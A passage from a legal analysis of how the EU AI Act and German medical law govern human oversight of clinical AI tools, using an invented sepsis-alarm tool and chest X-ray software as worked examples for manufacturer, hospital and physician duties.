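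A useful display would therefore show a message such as "Possible sepsis: about 1 in 7 patients with this alarm has it" next to the main values behind the alarm, when staff measured them, and which values are missing. It would also make clear that the absence of an alarm does not rule out sepsis.

The figure of 1 in 7 holds only where 2% of patients have sepsis. In an intensive care unit where 10% have it, the same tool would produce 80 true and 90 false alarms per 1,000 patients, so 47% of alarms would be right. A single figure for the whole hospital would mislead physicians in both places. The manufacturer cannot know how common sepsis is on each ward, so it has to let the hospital enter local figures or explain how to calculate them.

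Most such tools calculate a risk score and raise an alarm when the score passes a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more cases but also causes more false alarms. The figures below, also invented, show how three thresholds could change the results for the same 1,000 patients.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Missed cases | Share of alarms that are right |
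|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 80% | 18 | 196 | 2 | 8% |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 4 | 14% |
| High | 60% | 97% | 12 | 29 | 8 | 29% |

Moving from the middle to the low threshold finds two more patients with sepsis and adds 98 false alarms, or 49 for each additional case. If a physician spends 15 minutes on every alarm, the work grows from 28.5 to 53.5 hours. That may be justified if early treatment saves one of the two patients. It may also leave less time for other patients, and physicians who see mostly false alarms may begin to dismiss true ones. The best threshold depends on how one weighs late treatment against unnecessary antibiotics and lost time.

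A manufacturer that wants hospitals to choose their own threshold should have the whole permitted range assessed and describe it in the instructions. A hospital that goes outside that range could be making a substantial modification, which would make it the provider of the changed system under Article 25. The physician needs to know which setting is in use, because the same alarm is right 8% of the time at one setting and 29% at another.

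An alarm also hides differences between patients, because it is the same for a patient just above the threshold as for one far above it. The tool could instead show each patient's risk, which is more informative if the scores are well calibrated. In that case, about 30 of every 100 patients with a displayed risk of 30% have sepsis. A badly calibrated percentage is worse than a plain alarm because it looks more precise than it is.

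### What the instructions for use must contain

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use have to be concise, complete, correct and clear. Paragraph 3 lists their contents, and for the sepsis tool they would include:

- the intended purpose, and the level of accuracy that the manufacturer measured in tests;
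- known circumstances that make the tool less accurate or create risks, such as missing laboratory values;
- where appropriate, its performance in particular groups of patients, and the input data it needs;
- information that helps to explain and interpret its output;
- the oversight measures under Article 14, including those that the hospital has to carry out;
- changes that the manufacturer planned in advance and had assessed, such as yearly retraining;
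- the necessary hardware, the expected lifetime, maintenance and updates;
- where relevant, how the hospital can collect, store and read the logs, which are the tool's automatic records of events.

A manufacturer that stated only "sensitivity 80%, specificity 90%" would have given accuracy metrics, but few readers would conclude from them that most alarms are false. Since the instructions must also help deployers interpret the output, they should give the share of alarms that are correct at several rates of sepsis. Figures for particular groups also help deployers interpret the output. If the tool finds 85% of cases in younger patients but only 60% in patients over 80, a geriatric ward could not tell from an overall sensitivity of 80% that the tool misses more cases among its patients.

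Article 13 addresses the deployer, which here is the hospital. MDCG stresses that the deployer is not the same as the user of the device. A document could reach the hospital's purchasing department without ever reaching the physician. Article 14 partly closes this gap by requiring that the people who oversee the tool can interpret its output. The Bundesnetzagentur therefore advises manufacturers to consider Article 14 when they design the user interface to meet Article 13. It also suggests adding the AI information to the device's existing instructions, which avoids a separate document.

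### How far explanations help

*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines how explanations of individual predictions could help a real decision-support tool meet the AI Act. The tool, still in development, is for intensive care units that are full and need to free a bed. It predicts how much longer each patient will need intensive care, and how likely the patient is to die or to need readmission. It does not suggest whom to move, so the decision stays with the clinicians. The team combined a legal analysis with a workshop and interviews with clinicians, and accompanied one clinician on rounds.

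The predictions come from a neural network whose calculations nobody can follow directly, so the team adds explanations afterwards. One candidate method, SHAP, takes the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs. If the sepsis tool's average predicted risk is 2% and one patient's is 14%, SHAP distributes the 12-percentage-point difference. High lactate might add 7 points, a fast pulse 4 and fever 3, while normal blood pressure subtracts 2.

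In the intensive care tool, a heatmap shows the five most influential inputs over the preceding hours. Red marks values that lengthen the predicted stay, and green marks values that shorten it. The vocabulary can be confusing, because the developers call an effect that lengthens the stay "positive", although it is bad for the patient.

Hummel and colleagues conclude that such explanations can help clinicians question a prediction instead of simply accepting it, and so support transparency and human oversight. But an explanation does not show whether the prediction is right, and explanations alone cannot make a tool comply with the Act. Drawing on earlier research, they also warn that explanations can create unfounded trust and make an unsuitable system look acceptable.

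The sepsis tool could show both effects. Suppose the high lactate value came from another patient's blood sample. The explanation lists lactate first, so a physician who doubts the value can repeat the test. But if the model gives too much weight to a fast pulse in patients in pain after surgery, the explanation lists the pulse, which is a typical sign of sepsis, and makes the false alarm more convincing. The tool gives no explanation for the four patients it misses, because it raises no alarm for them.

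The team did not test whether clinicians decide better with the heatmap, and two of its five members work for the company developing the tool. The warning about the limits of explanations is therefore better supported than the hope that they will lead clinicians to rely on the tool the right amount. A manufacturer could avoid part of the problem by using a simpler model whose calculation the physician can follow. Article 14 leaves that choice to the manufacturer. A simple model can also be wrong, so the physician would still need to know how often its alarms are right.

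### What device law already covers

The Bundesnetzagentur wrote its paper after a 2025 pilot that simulated a regulatory sandbox, a setting in which companies develop AI under an authority's guidance. The pilot examined what the manufacturer of a device that already complies with the MDR must add when the device gains an AI component. The paper rates how far the MDR covers each AI Act requirement, based on the law at the end of 2025. The MDR mostly covers risk management, partly covers instructions and human oversight, and does not cover automatic event logging.

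The MDR supports oversight mainly through Annex I, which lists general safety and performance requirements. Manufacturers must first remove or reduce risks through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and finally provide safety information and, where appropriate, training. MDCG suggests treating human oversight as a risk control that follows the same order. Under this approach, a warning to physicians in the manual not to trust the tool blindly is the weakest control, and it does not excuse a design that the manufacturer could have made safer.

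ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, sets out a procedure for this. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the resulting harm is, reduces the risks, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer checks these estimates against experience.

The estimate depends on how many of the tool's missed cases staff are assumed to recognise. In the example, the tool misses 4 cases per 1,000 patients. If staff recognise 3 of them without help, one patient remains in danger. If staff come to rely on the tool and recognise only one, three remain in danger, although the software has not changed. A manufacturer that counts on physicians to recognise missed cases should therefore have evidence that they do. The MDCG likewise interprets the AI Act as requiring manufacturers to validate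 human oversight as well as accuracy.

Annex I also requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors as far as possible, taking into account the users' knowledge and surroundings. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, they can meet the usability requirements by following the process in the standard IEC 62366-1. Under this process, they evaluate the interface during development and again at the end, which can include tests with representative users under real conditions. For the sepsis tool, nurses and physicians could work through a simulated shift while the manufacturer records whether they notice warnings, match them to the right patient and find the button to dismiss them.

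Such a test can miss automation bias. A physician who reads a false alarm correctly and follows it has used the interface as the designer intended. If the simulated tool is always right, everyone who follows it passes. The manufacturer has to include false alarms and missed cases in the test to learn whether physicians can disregard a wrong output. Device law does not prevent this, and a careful manufacturer might do it anyway, but only the AI Act expressly mentions automation bias.

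The AI Act also covers more kinds of risk than the MDR and ISO 14971, which are mainly about physical harm. Articles 9 and 14 of the AI Act include risks to fundamental rights, including protection against discrimination. Safety risks and discrimination can overlap. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood through the skin, can give readings that are too high in patients with dark skin. A sepsis model that uses these readings could miss more cases in that group, which would be both a safety problem and unequal treatment.

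Article 8(2) of the AI Act allows the manufacturer to integrate the AI tests and documents into those it already has under the MDR, and MDCG strongly encourages this. One risk file can then contain the missed sepsis cases, the assumptions about the staff and the results of the tests with false alarms.

### The unfinished standard on oversight

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 14 lacks. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The EU has not yet cited the standard on human oversight.

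The number of the human oversight standard has also changed. The Bundesnetzagentur and VDE both expected one document, EN 18229-1, to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have since divided the subject. Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), now covers logging, and Part 3 covers human oversight. The German standards institute DIN published Part 3 as a draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October.

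The draft is DIN's most detailed guide so far to what manufacturers may have to do, although it is not specific to medicine. Its table of contents divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. It has clauses on how quickly people must react, on overload, and on cases where nobody can intervene in real time. It also covers tests for automation bias and functions to disregard, override or reverse an output. Only one clause heading is about preventing unreviewed outputs, and that clause covers biometric identification. This fits the view that the AI Act does not generally require every case to be reviewed, though a draft standard cannot settle what the law means.

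Among related standards, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment as a draft in May 2026, while the quality management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), already has the number of a finished European standard, EN 18286. A quality management system can ensure that a manufacturer tests its warning screen, but it does not define what makes such a screen good.

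Until the EU cites a finished standard on oversight, the manufacturer of the sepsis tool must show the notified body directly how its design meets Article 14. It can use the draft as a checklist, but following the draft creates no legal presumption that the tool complies. Makers of emergency triage software have less time to wait for the final version, because their duties may begin in December 2027.

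## Appointing and training the people who oversee the tool

The manufacturer may leave part of human oversight to the hospital, and Article 26 of the AI Act sets out what the hospital must do as deployer. For the sepsis tool, these duties start on 2 August 2028, as do the manufacturer's. They also apply to a practice with a single physician, who would have to oversee the tool personally. German law already regulates who may use a medical device and how a hospital must organise care, so a well-run hospital will find much of Article 26 familiar.

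### The duties in Article 26

Under paragraph 1, the hospital must take technical and organisational measures so that staff use the tool according to its instructions. If the manufacturer intends the tool only for adults, the hospital could disable it on the children's ward and tell staff who move between wards why.

Paragraph 2, as worded on the European Commission's page, requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". For the sepsis tool, competence includes recognising sepsis and judging whether an alarm fits the patient. Training covers this particular tool, including how many of its alarms are false, which patients it tends to miss and how to stop it. Authority means the overseers can disregard an alarm or stop the tool without first asking a superior. Support includes time, a deputy, technical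 help and access to the tool's data. The paragraph does not require the overseer to be a physician, and the hospital can divide the work among several people.

Under paragraph 4, the hospital must ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. A hospital may breach this duty if nurses on one ward write temperatures on paper and enter them once a day, because the tool then calculates the risk from old values.

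Under paragraph 5, the hospital must monitor the tool according to the instructions and, where relevant, inform the manufacturer of what it finds. If it has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the manufacturer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The Act uses the definition of risk from EU market surveillance law, which is a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. If the tool misses 20% of sepsis cases according to its instructions, a single missed case does not show such a risk, but the hospital probably has to suspend use if it finds that the tool misses 40%.

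The Act does not settle whether a hospital may suspend only part of a system's use. If the tool fails only in patients over 80, a complete stop would deprive younger patients of useful warnings. The wording, "suspend the use of that system", suggests a complete stop, but a hospital could argue that switching the tool off for patients over 80 removes the risk. The hospital would be sensible to raise this with the authority when reporting the problem.

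After a serious incident, the hospital must immediately inform the manufacturer, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include malfunctions that lead, even indirectly, to death or serious harm to health. For medical devices, Article 73(10) of the AI Act requires manufacturers to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers deaths and injuries. Article 26(5) contains no such limit for hospitals, so a hospital that reports a death only under device law takes a legal risk.

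### What German law already required

Germany's ordinance for operators of medical devices dates from 1998. An earlier version, Gesetze im Internet's *Medizinproduktebetreiberverordnung*, allowed operators to entrust a device only to qualified people instructed in its use, and the 2025 version keeps this rule. The draft in the Bundesrat's *Verordnung zur Neufassung der Medizinprodukte-Betreiberverordnung und zur Änderung der Medizinprodukte-Abgabeverordnung* (2024) also restricts devices to their intended purpose and requires users to check that a device works before they use it.

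Hospitals could once skip instructing staff on a device if it was self-explanatory. According to the Kompetenzzentrum Hygiene und Medizinprodukte, they can now do so only if EU device law allows the manufacturer to omit instructions for use. The MDR never allows this for class IIb devices such as a typical sepsis tool, so staff need instruction in the tool however simple it looks. Aktionsbündnis Patientensicherheit (2021), a German alliance for patient safety, says operators must also provide the resources for instruction and name the people responsible for it. It warns that instruction does not replace training on the device.

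A health facility with more than 20 staff needs a safety officer for medical devices, and since 2025 an operator with several sites needs one for each site of that size. The officer is the contact for authorities and manufacturers, and coordinates the hospital's reports and corrective measures. A new section 17 of the ordinance took effect in August 2025 and adds duties for certain software, including instruction and IT security checks. In its *Stellungnahme der Deutschen Krankenhausgesellschaft*, the German hospital federation had objected to the proposed duties for class IIb and III software as additional bureaucracy.

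German courts also require hospitals to organise staff, equipment and procedures so that patients receive competent specialist care at all hours. In 1985 the Federal Court of Justice held that a hospital must not schedule physicians for operations when they are exhausted from night duty. By the same reasoning, a hospital should not rely on one physician to answer sepsis alarms if that physician may spend half the night in the operating theatre. A hospital can be liable for damages if its poor organisation injures a patient.

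| Duty under Article 26 | What German law already requires | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Use as instructed | Use only for the intended purpose; users must follow the instructions | Measures by the hospital to ensure this |
| Competence and training | Qualified users with instruction in the device | Competence and training for oversight as well as use |
| Authority | Physicians' responsibility for treatment | An express requirement for all overseers |
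| Support | Adequate staff and organisation | A specific duty that an authority can enforce |
| Suitable input data | Connected devices must work safely together | An express duty covering the data themselves |
| Monitoring | A check before use, and maintenance | Monitoring while the tool is in operation |
| Suspension | No use of devices with dangerous defects | Suspension when correct use may present a risk, and notice to the authority |
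| Incident reports | Reports to the federal device authority, BfArM | Immediate notice to the manufacturer and the AI Act authority |

### How much Article 26(2) adds

In an article on shared decision-making in medicine, Saskia Kaltenbrunner accepts that Article 26(2) of the AI Act could create a new obligation, but argues that hospitals would to some extent already have taken the measures it requires to comply with the duty of care in medical law or with Article 22 of the GDPR. On this view, the Act mostly offers a chance to develop clearer European standards for oversight.

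The argument is convincing for competence and training. A hospital that lets a temporary physician use the sepsis tool without instruction already breaks the operators' ordinance. Article 22 of the GDPR adds less, because it concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, and a physician decides whether to treat sepsis.

The argument is weaker for authority and support. The ordinance regulates who may use a device on a patient, but does not require anyone to oversee how the device performs across patients. The safety officer's role is the closest to this, but it involves coordinating reports and does not require looking for errors. A hospital could instruct every user, appoint a safety officer and still have nobody who would notice if the tool began missing twice as many cases as before.

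Article 26 applies before anyone is injured, and an authority can enforce it without a patient having to prove anything, which is a larger change than the training requirement. A defender of Kaltenbrunner's view could reply that a court would find the hospital negligent if it let a faulty tool run for months. It probably would, but only after a patient had suffered harm and sued.

Clearer standards are still to come. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) announced further guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers. They also noted that such guidelines are not binding and that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

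### The hospital's freedom to organise

Article 26(3) preserves other EU and national duties, as well as the hospital's freedom to organise its own resources when it implements the manufacturer's oversight measures. If the instructions require a clinician to assess every alarm within 30 minutes, the hospital can give this task to the ward physician or to a team that covers the whole building, but it cannot leave alarms unanswered at night. If it lacks the staff, it has to find them or, if the instructions allow use for part of the day, stop using the tool at night.

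A hospital can choose how to organise oversight, but it must still provide it. Because the paragraph states that the duties in paragraphs 1 and 2 are "without prejudice" to this freedom, a hospital might claim that a staff shortage excuses it from appointing anyone. That broader reading would deprive paragraph 2 of most of its effect, and the text ties the freedom to the purpose of implementing oversight.

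German law limits the choice further by reserving some tasks for physicians, even where the AI Act would accept a nurse. Employment law also matters if the hospital records how quickly each physician answers alarms. In private hospitals, the works council has a say in the use of technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Analysing results by ward rather than by physician is often enough to find faults in the tool, and it avoids some of these employment law issues.

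### AI literacy after the Omnibus

Article 4, which also covers dictation software and chatbots, has applied since February 2025. The original version required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. According to Osborne Clarke's comparison, the amended version requires only measures that support literacy, not a particular level. The hospital must take account of employees' knowledge and experience, the context of use, and the people it uses the system on.

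In recital 8 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council justify the change by citing the burden on small organisations and arguing that a strict duty does not suit every provider and deployer. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply. Neither Article 99 of the AI Act nor the German implementing act lists a fine for breaching Article 4.

The softer wording does not lower the standard in Article 26(2). A general online course on the strengths and weaknesses of AI may satisfy Article 4 for a physician who only dictates letters. It would not be enough for the same physician to oversee sepsis alarms, because Article 26(2) requires the competence and training needed for that task.

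### Why triage needs a fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess, before first use, how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights. It applies to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2), meaning those listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The sepsis tool is high-risk under Article 6(1), so the hospital does not have to do this assessment. Annex III lists emergency triage, so Article 27 covers triage software even when it is also a medical device.

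The duty applies to bodies governed by public law and to private entities that provide public services. Recital 96 of the AI Act mentions healthcare as an area where private entities provide such services. So a private hospital with an emergency department will probably need the assessment too.

For triage software, the hospital must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, whom this may affect and what harm could result. Patients who speak little German, for example, may describe their symptoms less precisely and receive too low a priority. The hospital must also explain how people oversee the system, what it will do if harm occurs and how patients can complain. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. Since the Omnibus, it can refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating them.

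The Act's structure explains the exclusion of most devices from Article 27 better than their risks do. The Act treats the sepsis tool mainly as a product that a manufacturer and a notified body must make safe, but a tool that relies on pulse oximeters can also put patients with dark skin at a disadvantage. The hospital will usually need a data protection impact assessment for such a tool, because the GDPR requires one for large-scale processing of health data. That assessment can cover discrimination, but Article 27 would also have required the hospital to describe how it oversees the tool.

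### Who enforces the duties in Germany

Germany's implementing act, KI-MIG, appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt on 28 July 2026 (*Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026) and took effect the next day. The act determines which authorities enforce the AI Act and how. It adds no substantive duties for providers or deployers, as the law firm overview *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) explains.

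The Bundesnetzagentur is responsible unless the act names another authority. For medical devices, section 2(2) names the authorities that already monitor the market under device law, mainly those of the Länder, the German federal states. BfArM, the federal institute for medicines and medical devices, deals with classification and product risks, as the industry association BVMed's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2025) notes. A private hospital with a sepsis tool therefore answers to a device authority, while a private ambulance company whose dispatch software is not a device answers to the Bundesnetzagentur.

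Public hospitals may have one authority supervising their AI and another supervising their devices, because under section 2(6) Land law determines who supervises AI that public bodies of the Länder use. Section 17 also exempts public bodies from fines, whereas a private hospital that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

A university hospital under public law is probably exempt from fines. KI-MIG takes its definition of a public body from the Federal Data Protection Act, which treats some public enterprises as private when they compete in the market. KI-MIG does not refer to that exception, and this omission supports exempting the hospitals. However, Simmons & Simmons doubt whether a complete exemption is lawful, because Article 99(8) of the AI Act lets member states decide "to what extent" they fine public bodies, but arguably not whether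 to fine them at all.

Even without fines, an authority can investigate a public hospital and order it to correct its use of a tool. It normally has to hear the body that supervises the hospital first, except in urgent cases. For medical devices, certain orders take effect immediately even if the hospital challenges them.

The Bundesnetzagentur keeps several central tasks. It receives complaints and forwards them to the responsible authority, and its coordination centre shares expertise with other authorities and promotes uniform answers to legal questions. But Simmons & Simmons note that the act has no binding procedure for disagreements between authorities. They also say that Germany's whistleblower law now protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, which could help a physician whose hospital ignores warnings about a tool.

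The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) adds a requirement to evaluate this structure for the first time within 18 months, by late January 2028. The device duties start six months later, so this evaluation will come too early to show how well the authorities enforce Article 26 against hospitals that use AI devices.

### An assignment for one ward

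Suppose a ward treats 1,000 patients a year and the tool raises 114 alarms, as at the middle threshold in the earlier example. If a third of the alarms come at night, a physician who covers five such wards receives 190 night alarms a year, or about one every second night. This is manageable if each alarm takes 15 minutes. But an alarm may come while the physician is resuscitating someone else, so the plan needs to name a substitute.

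The hospital could assign the work as follows. The response times are examples, and the manufacturer's instructions may require shorter ones.

| Task | Person responsible | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| See the patient within 10 minutes of an alarm | The patient's nurse | The nurse in charge of the shift |
| Review the alarm within 30 minutes | Ward physician by day, physician on duty at night | Senior physician on call |
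| Switch the tool off on the ward | Physician on duty | The nurse in charge of the shift |
| Watch the error rate and stop the tool across the hospital | A named senior physician, as oversight lead | A named deputy |
| Send reports to the manufacturer and authorities | Safety officer for medical devices | A named deputy |

The physician on duty or the nurse in charge can switch the tool off without asking for permission, for example when it shows one patient's blood results under another patient's name. Whoever does so then informs the other wards, and the nurses begin calculating a simple risk score by hand at fixed intervals. Only the oversight lead may restart the tool, and only after the IT department has found the cause.

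The oversight lead compares the alarms with the final diagnoses, including those of patients with sepsis for whom the tool raised no alarm. A single ward has too few cases to reliably detect a decline in the tool's sensitivity. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, the tool would miss 8 cases a year there instead of 4, a difference that could be due to chance. Across ten similar wards, the same decline would raise the number of missed cases in three months from 10 to 20, which the lead should notice. A small practice cannot collect enough cases to detect such a decline, so it depends more on the manufacturer's figures and on reports from other users.

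An appointment may exist only on paper if the hospital has named a head of department who is never there at night, or an oversight lead who has neither time set aside nor access to the alarm data. Instruction records that leave out temporary physicians or predate the last major update are another sign. The alarm data may also show that physicians order antibiotics after nearly every alarm, although six out of seven are false, or that they dismiss nearly all alarms within seconds. In either case, they are probably not reviewing the alarms.

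The hospital can check its oversight arrangement by calling the ward at three in the morning. The physician on duty should know who answers an alarm when there is an emergency elsewhere, and the nurse in charge should know how to switch the tool off.

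## Deciding which steps a physician must take in person

The AI Act would let an experienced nurse oversee the sepsis tool and does not require anyone to approve each alarm. Under German law, only licensed people may provide treatment, and physicians are expected to carry out the core of it themselves.

### The German rules on who may treat a patient

The Heilpraktiker Act sets the outer limit (*Gesetz über die berufsmäßige Ausübung der Heilkunde ohne Bestallung (Heilpraktikergesetz)*, Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1939). Under section 1, anyone who wants to practise medicine without being a licensed physician needs a permit, and practising without a licence or permit is a crime punishable by a fine or up to a year in prison. Practising medicine means any professional or commercial activity to detect, cure or relieve disease, suffering or bodily harm in people, even in someone else's service.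 According to a Bavarian administrative rule, *Erfordernis der Erlaubnis*, the courts narrow this definition to activities generally thought to require medical expertise.

The treatment contract adds a duty owed to the patient. Section 630b BGB applies the rules on service contracts, and section 613 requires whoever owes a service to perform it in person in case of doubt. The Bremen chamber of physicians' leaflet *Delegation ärztlicher Leistungen* concludes that personal performance is the rule and delegation the exception. On an ordinary ward the hospital owes the treatment, so patients cannot insist on a particular physician unless they have paid extra for one. Because section 613 applies only "in case of doubt", the parties can agree otherwise, but no agreement with a patient can set aside the Heilpraktiker Act. Section 19 of the model professional code repeats the duty of personal performance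 for physicians in practice.

Under the payment rules in sections 15 and 28 SGB V, helpers likewise act on a physician's orders. According to the legal publisher Haufe, a Heilpraktiker with a valid permit cannot bill the statutory insurers, even in an emergency. For private patients, section 4(2) of the physicians' fee schedule (GOÄ) lets physicians bill for their own services and for those that others perform under their supervision and professional instruction.

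Parliament can loosen these rules and recently did so. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Gesundheit* (2025), nurses are to perform certain tasks previously reserved by law to physicians, depending on their qualifications. The nurses' association DBfK (2025) explains that the new section 15a SGB V allows nurses to do this on their own responsibility and on the basis of a nursing diagnosis. Extending these tasks to nurses, a trained profession, required a statute, and no comparable provision exists for software.

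### What counts as a physician-only task

German law reserves a wide range of tasks to physicians, who may delegate many of them if they keep the responsibility. Physician-only tasks are those they may not delegate at all. *Persönliche Leistungserbringung* (2008), joint guidance from the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer) and the national association of insurance physicians (Kassenärztliche Bundesvereinigung), gives three reasons for making a task physician-only: its difficulty, its danger to the patient, and the unpredictability of the patient's reaction. Danger includes harm that becomes apparent only later, for example because an assistant missed a pathological finding.

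The guidance lists seven such tasks. Nearly the same list appears in section 2 of the *Vereinbarung über die Delegation ärztlicher Leistungen an nichtärztliches Personal* (Kassenärztliche Bundesvereinigung and GKV-Spitzenverband, 2013), an annex to the framework agreement between the insurance physicians and the statutory insurers. Both documents also describe what staff may contribute. The last column of the table applies the same division of work to software.

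| Physician-only task | What staff may contribute | Comparable use of software |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | Go through a questionnaire, which the physician checks in conversation | Collect the patient's answers before the consultation |
| Deciding that a measure is medically indicated | Carry out the X-ray once a physician has ordered it | Suggest a test for the physician to order |
| Examining the patient | Measure blood pressure, record an ECG, take blood | Calculate a risk from these values |
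| Making the diagnosis | Prepare findings on cervical smears, with special training and under a specialist | Draft a finding |
| Informing and advising the patient | Hand out and explain standard material | Show the material before the conversation |
| Deciding on treatment | Carry out the physician's decision | Propose a drug and a dose |
| Invasive treatment and the core of operations | Assist, and check wounds afterwards | Guide an instrument that the surgeon controls |

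The framework agreement binds physicians who treat statutory patients outside hospitals. The guidance is not a law, and it is 18 years old. On a hospital ward, the list is therefore mainly evidence of what the profession considers proper care. A court could depart from it, but a hospital that did so would need a good explanation.

Under the list, a nurse may respond to an alarm from the sepsis tool by seeing the patient, repeating the measurements and taking blood that a physician has ordered. A physician must examine the patient, decide whether they have sepsis and choose the treatment. Section 48 of the Medicines Act separately requires a physician's prescription for antibiotics. In outpatient care, the framework agreement also bars physicians from delegating the first intravenous dose of a drug.

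Automatic test orders are harder to classify. Suppose every alarm triggers an order for blood cultures under a protocol that the head of department signed once. The Bundesärztekammer and Kassenärztliche Bundesvereinigung accept orders for a particular patient but reject general orders that practice staff carry out while the physician is away for long periods, so the signed protocol may not count as the physician's order. It is safer for the system to prepare each order and for the physician on duty to release it with one click.

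### Whether rules on delegation can apply to software

The delegation rules refer to people. SGB V mentions help from other "persons", and the framework agreement requires a written arrangement that gives the physician authority to instruct the employee. A hospital cannot make such an arrangement with a program. On this reading, software is a device that the physician uses like an ECG machine.

Hauck (2024), a former judge at the Federal Social Court, supports this for statutory insurance in *KI in der GKV aus rechtlicher Sicht*. Hauck argues that "Dr. KI" clearly cannot become a provider of medical services, because the statute determines who can be a provider and nobody can create a new legal person by private arrangement. Every medical service needs a licensed human to whom the law can attribute it. When a practice uses machines for radiation treatment, for example, the law attributes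 the service to the physician who monitors the work. A specialist must therefore review any diagnosis or treatment that AI proposes, in Hauck's view to secure the standard of care as well as for liability reasons.

The opposing view is based on who controls the treatment. In a chapter of Ruschemeier and Steinrötter's *Der Einsatz von KI & Robotik in der Medizin* (2024), Eichelberger argues that using a system that has taken over control of the treatment comes close to delegating to a non-physician, which the law forbids for core tasks. To prevent this ban from blocking useful systems, Eichelberger suggests certifying them and partly treating them as equivalent to a physician. In the talk of the same year, Eichelberger called this "Zukunftsmusik", something for the distant future.

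Physicians cannot leave physician-only tasks, such as diagnosis, to software, whether or not the delegation rules cover it. If the rules do cover software, the ban on delegating a diagnosis applies. If they cover only people, as a manufacturer might argue, the physician must still make the diagnosis, because delegation is an exception to the duty of personal performance and that exception would not extend to software.

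The choice between the views matters more for tasks that physicians may delegate. The Bundesärztekammer and Kassenärztliche Bundesvereinigung adjust supervision to the helper's qualifications. The physician checks a trained assistant's certificate, confirms at the start that the work is good, and then spot-checks it. An untrained helper first needs instruction and regular monitoring. The physician may rely on a fellow specialist's work after they have done it together once, and has to check it only if there are concrete reasons for doubt.

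The rules for a trained assistant would also work for software. The CE mark would replace the certificate, a test on the hospital's own patients would replace the first weeks of joint work, and sampling would follow. In effect, the hospital would be supervising the system. Unlike an assistant, however, a program can change overnight, so the hospital would have to repeat the initial test after an update. Treating a program as a fellow specialist would go much further, since the physician would then need to check it only when something seemed wrong.

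A CE mark alone cannot justify letting software perform a task reserved for physicians. The mark concerns a product's safety and performance for a stated purpose, whereas a physician's licence rests on broad training. Even the licence creates only a rebuttable presumption of minimum competence, as Haufe explains. A legislature could attach a similar presumption to software certified for a narrow task, such as recognising a collapsed lung. Until it does, the delegation rules are a sensible model for supervising software that does delegable work, but they do not allow software to perform any physician-only task.

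### Software that drafts a finding

A radiology program marks a shadow on a chest X-ray and writes "suspected pneumonia, right lower lobe". A radiologist then looks at the image, corrects the text and signs it. EU and German law both allow this. The closest precedent involving human staff is the reading of cervical smears, where a trained assistant may prepare the finding under a specialist's supervision.

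A physician must do more than sign the report. According to the Bundesärztekammer and the Kassenärztliche Bundesvereinigung, physicians must personally assess the X-rays they order, partly to decide whether further images are necessary. A radiologist who reads only the program's draft report and not the image has left the diagnosis to the program. Whether the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions apply also depends on whether the review is real or a formality.

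The physician must also be able to check the draft. Hauck rules out systems in medical care that are a mere black box to the user, because the physician could not explain the treatment well enough for the patient to give valid consent. That seems too strict if it means the physician must understand the program's calculation. Radiologists can verify a shadow on an image without knowing why the program marked it. The objection is stronger for a risk score, because the patient's record may contain nothing to compare it with.

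### Normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark in 2022 for ChestLink, a program that issues reports on chest X-rays it classifies as normal. A radiologist reads the other X-rays. The manufacturer aims to save specialists the time they spend on healthy lungs.

In an invented example, a program screens 1,000 X-rays, 300 of which show something abnormal. The program is cautious and clears only 280 of the 700 normal images, but it also clears 3 of the abnormal ones. Radiologists then read the remaining 717 images, and 3 patients receive a wrong report that no physician has seen. If a radiologist rechecks one in 20 of the cleared images, the chance of finding at least one of the three errors is about 14%. Over a year, such checks would show whether the error rate is rising, but they would rarely help the patients who received wrong reports.

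The AI Act does not rule this out. The hospital could appoint a radiologist to watch the error rate and stop the program if necessary, provided that this oversight is adequate for the risk and follows the manufacturer's instructions. German law probably rules it out in ordinary care. The guidance reserves the reporting of technical examinations for physicians, with no exception for easy or normal images, and it expressly mentions missed findings as a reason for reserving a task. A finding of "normal" is also a diagnosis, since it may lead the treating physician to stop looking for pneumonia. Radiation protection law adds its own requirements.

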